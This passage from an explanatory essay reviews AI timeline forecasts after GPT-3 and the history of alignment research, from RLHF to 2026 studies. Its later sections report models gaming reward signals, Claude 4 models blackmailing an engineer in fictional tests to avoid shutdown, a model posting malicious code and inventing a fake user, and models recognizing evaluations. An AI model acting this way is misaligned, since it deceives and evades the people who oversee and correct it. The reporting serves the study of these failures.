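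GPT-3 played a small part in Cotra's forecast. She did most of the work on it between May 2019 and July 2020, and based it more on brains than on the abilities of existing models. GPT-3 mainly served as a reference point for the size of training runs in 2020 and for what a model could learn from tasks lasting about a second.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for advanced AI to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. The main reason was that she changed what she was forecasting. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. AI also seemed able to learn coding from short tasks, so she gave separate weight to the possibility that a scaled-up GPT would suffice. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought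 in 2020, by nearly a factor of ten. The continued success of scaling affected her forecast less, because in her original model she had already given an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work with enough compute.

DeepMind's 2022 correction to the scaling recipe pushed back the date for advanced AI in Cotra's model, even though it let developers reach a given loss with less compute. Cotra had set the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and the correction meant that a network of that size needed more data.

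Cotra's timelines have shortened again since then. A later comment implies about a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a less demanding milestone, AI that speeds up AI research tenfold.

### Why Cotra's date was too late

Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which credits Cotra with foreseeing that scaling would drive progress and with coming close on spending and hardware prices. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data showed a yearly gain of 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

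Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for something nobody has built. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, so her estimated rate would have been much too low even without that adjustment.

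Small differences in annual growth have large effects over a gap this size. By Astral Codex Ten's account, compute adjusted for better algorithms was supposed to grow 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. If a transformative model needs a trillion (10¹²) times the effective compute of 2020, and growth stays constant:

at 3.6 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or about 2042

at 10.7 times a year: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or about 2032

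Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her model was more complicated than this division. The same data help explain why Jones's forecast was too early. Training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, not counting gains from algorithms, so a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years.

Nostalgebraist had noticed at the time that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper, but objected mainly to Cotra's assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research later pointed out that Cotra should have used ranges for important inputs, and that using single values made the model overconfident. This criticism seems right. Another forecaster recalls putting different numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. The model's structure could support either date, and most of the disagreement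 was about inputs that nobody knew well.

### Scoring the forecasts

The medians from the 2020 thread can't be scored yet, since the earliest was June 2030, but forecasts of narrower achievements can be. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and finds that, overall, the researchers were about right. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 then surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

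The most recent scoring of forecasts, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers about 18 months, so it tests how well people predicted today's systems and not how they responded to GPT-3. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

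| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
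| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd blames some of the other misses on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue, by contrast, now looks too high.

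One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath; the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. People seem reasonably good at extending a trend by a year, but worse at guessing whether it will speed up.

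A forecaster can also score well without understanding what would cause the progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach before the 2050s. So far, the approach Cotra modeled has advanced much faster than she projected. Yudkowsky's dates therefore look better than hers, even though her account of how AI would advance has held up better.

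## Alignment experiments on language models before and after GPT-3

Alignment research tries to make AI do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for prosaic alignment in November 2016, three and a half years before GPT-3. This approach assumes that developers will build advanced AI by scaling up roughly the methods they already use. If so, he argued, safety researchers can start before advanced AI exists by practicing on current systems.

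Christiano put the chance of that at only "more than 10%", so his case depended on what would happen if it came true. Developers would probably use reinforcement learning, and nobody knew how to design rewards that captured human wishes. He imagined an automated company that had learned to maximize profit. While it was weak, the law could restrain it and its shareholders would benefit. A much stronger one might also extort people and influence governments, and nobody would have a ready way to give it a better goal. He didn't expect building such a system to teach anyone how to align it.

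Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research would be worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Existing methods were also most likely to be enough if it arrived that soon.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that aligning such systems was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, because such an argument would have to rule out every possible solution. He added that if they were right, strong evidence would be valuable because it might persuade developers to coordinate on a different approach.

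### Safety research as a reason to build larger models

GPT-3 made Christiano's premise look more likely, but safety research had already helped bring about GPT-3. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical safety problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

A year later the two men worked with Tom Brown on a possible remedy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team fitted a second network to those choices and used its predictions as the score. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did.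 About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a scoring rule.

Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that, for its alignment experiments, his team needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too limited, which gave the safety researchers a reason to help train GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper then named learning a model's objective from people as a promising next step. By Hao's account, Amodei also had motives besides safety. He came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to general intelligence, and wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible so that OpenAI would stay ahead.

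In his August 2020 talk, Brown asked other researchers to make models easier to interpret and more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. He called such work an obvious public good, because every laboratory had the same problems and could adopt a solution at once. He also asked researchers to write down what they expected from AI and what would change their minds.

### How human feedback trains a language model

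The method from 2017 is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

The team first fine-tuned each model on summaries that people had written. Contractors then read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The full dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons.

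Next, the team trained a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to give each summary a single number, r. The loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ is the score of the summary the person preferred and r₂ is the score of the other one. The function σ turns the gap between them into a probability. With a gap of 0, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first summary, with a gap of 1 about 73%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. If the model scores a summary 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 when the person prefers that summary and 1.31 when they prefer the other. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

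Finally, the team trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write summaries that earn a high total reward:

total reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

The second term penalizes drift by comparing the probability the model now gives its summary with the probability it would have given before this stage of training. If the summary has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β, where β is a number the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the model could move toward strange text that is unlike the reward model's training data and mistakenly gets a high score.

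When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, the predicted score kept rising while people's ratings of the summaries fell. A similar problem had appeared in the 2017 project, where a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person judging the clip. More comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences wrongly, but they don't help if the people themselves are fooled.

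### What the early experiments found

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference fell by about 5 percentage points, but people still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so people would often disagree with even a perfect reward model.

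In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans found that the largest language models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, their test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a similar model with 125 million. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you might develop arthritis. In its best setting, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

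Larger models probably did worse on TruthfulQA because a better predictor of human text is also better at reproducing human mistakes. Lin's team had made the test harder for GPT-3 by discarding many questions that it answered correctly, but the same trend appeared in other families of models. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions, so their lower scores on TruthfulQA aren't evidence that they had learned less. TruthfulQA shows that low loss and honest answers are different goals, which was one of the doubts about pure prediction that Brown's team had raised.

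Later in 2021, a group at Anthropic led by Amanda Askell tested how well simple alignment methods worked on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Brown and Andy Jones were among the co-authors. The group placed 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's question. This improved the larger models' behavior with almost no loss of their other abilities, but small models lost some ability. The group also found that when people had ranked several outputs from best to worst, models trained on the rankings improved faster with size than models trained to imitate the best examples. Training on human judgments had little advantage over imitation when outputs were simply judged right or wrong.

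In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied all three stages of RLHF to GPT-3 so that it would follow instructions instead of just continuing text. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

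| Measure | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Invents facts when asked to use only a given text | 41% | 21% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | baseline | about twice as many |
| Compute for training (petaflop/s-days) | 3,640 | about 60 more for the RLHF stage |

Training InstructGPT from GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But InstructGPT scored somewhat lower on standard language tests, though mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered most of the loss. It would also follow harmful instructions, and it produced more offensive text than GPT-3 when users asked for it.

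These models are now obsolete, but the experiments showed that much of GPT-3's apparent weakness as an assistant came from its training objective, which people could change with few resources. They did not settle whether the method produces a model that tries to help or one that has learned what its raters like, because all the main results are based on the raters' judgments.

### Cotra's proposal and MIRI's reply

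The raters in these experiments could usually tell a good answer from a bad one. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts depended on scaling, proposed studying cases where they couldn't. In "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models", she pointed out that GPT-3 had probably absorbed more medical knowledge than most patients have, but might answer a question about symptoms the way people do on forums. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could train it to give the best advice it could.

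To study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, researchers can choose one that knows more than one group, such as patients, but less than another, such as doctors. They let only the patients train the model, with whatever tools help them judge it, and then ask the doctors whether its advice is good. If it is, the method of supervision worked. Cotra thought this work would give researchers practice on a small version of a problem they would face later.

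Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at MIRI, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky was hopeful about the project mainly because it exposed the deeper problem that nobody knew where GPT-3 kept its medical knowledge or how to make it use that knowledge. He wanted researchers to look for the answer inside the network rather than find new ways to influence its behavior from outside. He expected everyone to die if people understood superhuman AI no better than they understood GPT-3. Hubinger agreed that research on what happens inside language models was the most valuable kind of standard machine learning work.

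Both sides wanted experiments on GPT-3, but they disagreed about what a success would prove. If the patients did train the model to satisfy the doctors, the result would hold only for a model that the doctors can check. Once a model knows more than every available expert, nobody can perform the last step of Cotra's test, and good advice will look the same as advice that is merely convincing. The test also does little to identify a model that behaves well only because it expects to be checked.

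### Did safety researchers speed up the race?

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, has argued that the future founders of Anthropic did more harm than good. Ellen calls them "moderate accelerationists" who made GPT larger as fast as they could, published scaling laws that competitors could use to follow them, and used RLHF to turn GPT into a sellable product. Ellen relies heavily on Hao's reporting. Some OpenAI researchers wanted to scale more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but warns that the post "is not a balanced analysis".

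Christiano had answered the argument about RLHF in 2023, in "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He considered RLHF the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and thought researchers had to get it working before they could study how it fails. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because training on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well and other people would soon have invented RLHF anyway. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden what models could already do, making progress more sudden when people found out.

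The claim about examples of good answers seems too strong. In the summarization experiment that Christiano led, a model trained with human feedback outperformed one ten times larger trained by imitation. His point that others would have found the feedback method is more convincing, since it needs little beyond a language model and some contractors.

The same is harder to say of GPT-3. In an August 2020 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter argued that larger models were so obviously useful that other companies would have built them within "a handful of years" at most. Gwern replied that if advanced AI was near, a handful of years could be a large fraction of the time left. Rivals were slow to copy GPT-3, so there is a stronger case that the decision to scale GPT accelerated AI than that RLHF did, although nobody can measure by how many years.

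People at OpenAI thought early progress might be safer because, if researchers waited while computers got cheaper, someone could later scale AI up very suddenly. Christiano wrote in 2023 that this effect seemed to have been real. He guessed that avoiding it was worth more than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had advanced more slowly. Ellen objects that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so the purchases may not have used up any of the spare capacity. Both points are plausible, and neither writer gives figures for comparing them.

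Amodei bases his own defense on how safety research makes progress. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with a venture capitalist, he said that theorists working separately from AI development had not been very successful, and that the best solutions "almost always involve AI itself". Strong models can judge other models' answers and help interpret weaker ones. He wanted developers to alternate between making models more capable and proving them safe enough to continue.

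Recent work supports him on the first point. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This shows that capable models are useful for safety research, but it doesn't answer Ellen, because they would have been just as useful if they had arrived later.

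### Human feedback in 2026

By 2025 models were doing long tasks with software tools, and RLHF on conversations had not prepared them for this. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behavior mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat.

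The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of three kinds of test scenario. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with more data to about 1%. The team got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

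The team also tried using the RLHF reward model to choose the training examples, but this worked even less well than the method that reached 15%. Like Claude, the reward model was poor at recognizing good behavior in these situations, and a reward model is no more reliable than Claude in situations that neither has learned about.

Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Lindsey (2026) later reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible with the May results, which came from a few carefully built datasets and a limited set of tests, but they make those results look more like a promising exception than the rule.

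Brown's 2020 request has also not been met. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but it has now turned to more immediate problems, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less.

Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, holds a view that is fairly common there. Writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Events in 2026 made his judgment of current models harder to defend. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then invented a fake user to persuade the code's maintainer that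 this was reasonable, according to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*.

Christiano told this story in Toronto in November to illustrate how models learn to game their grading. He argued that training rewards them for scoring well, not for helping. The incident fits that account but doesn't prove it, since nobody has traced the behavior to a particular reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a related explanation for this and other incidents, blaming weak operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The developers had also switched off some safeguards for the test.

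Better tests may not solve the problem, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. If so, models recognizing the test could partly explain low rates of misbehavior in experiments like Kutasov's.

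The automated researchers succeeded on problems where a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, where a human judge can miss a mistake. Cotra's question about the patients and the doctors is hard to supervise in this way, as is most of what people would want from a model more capable than themselves. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves.
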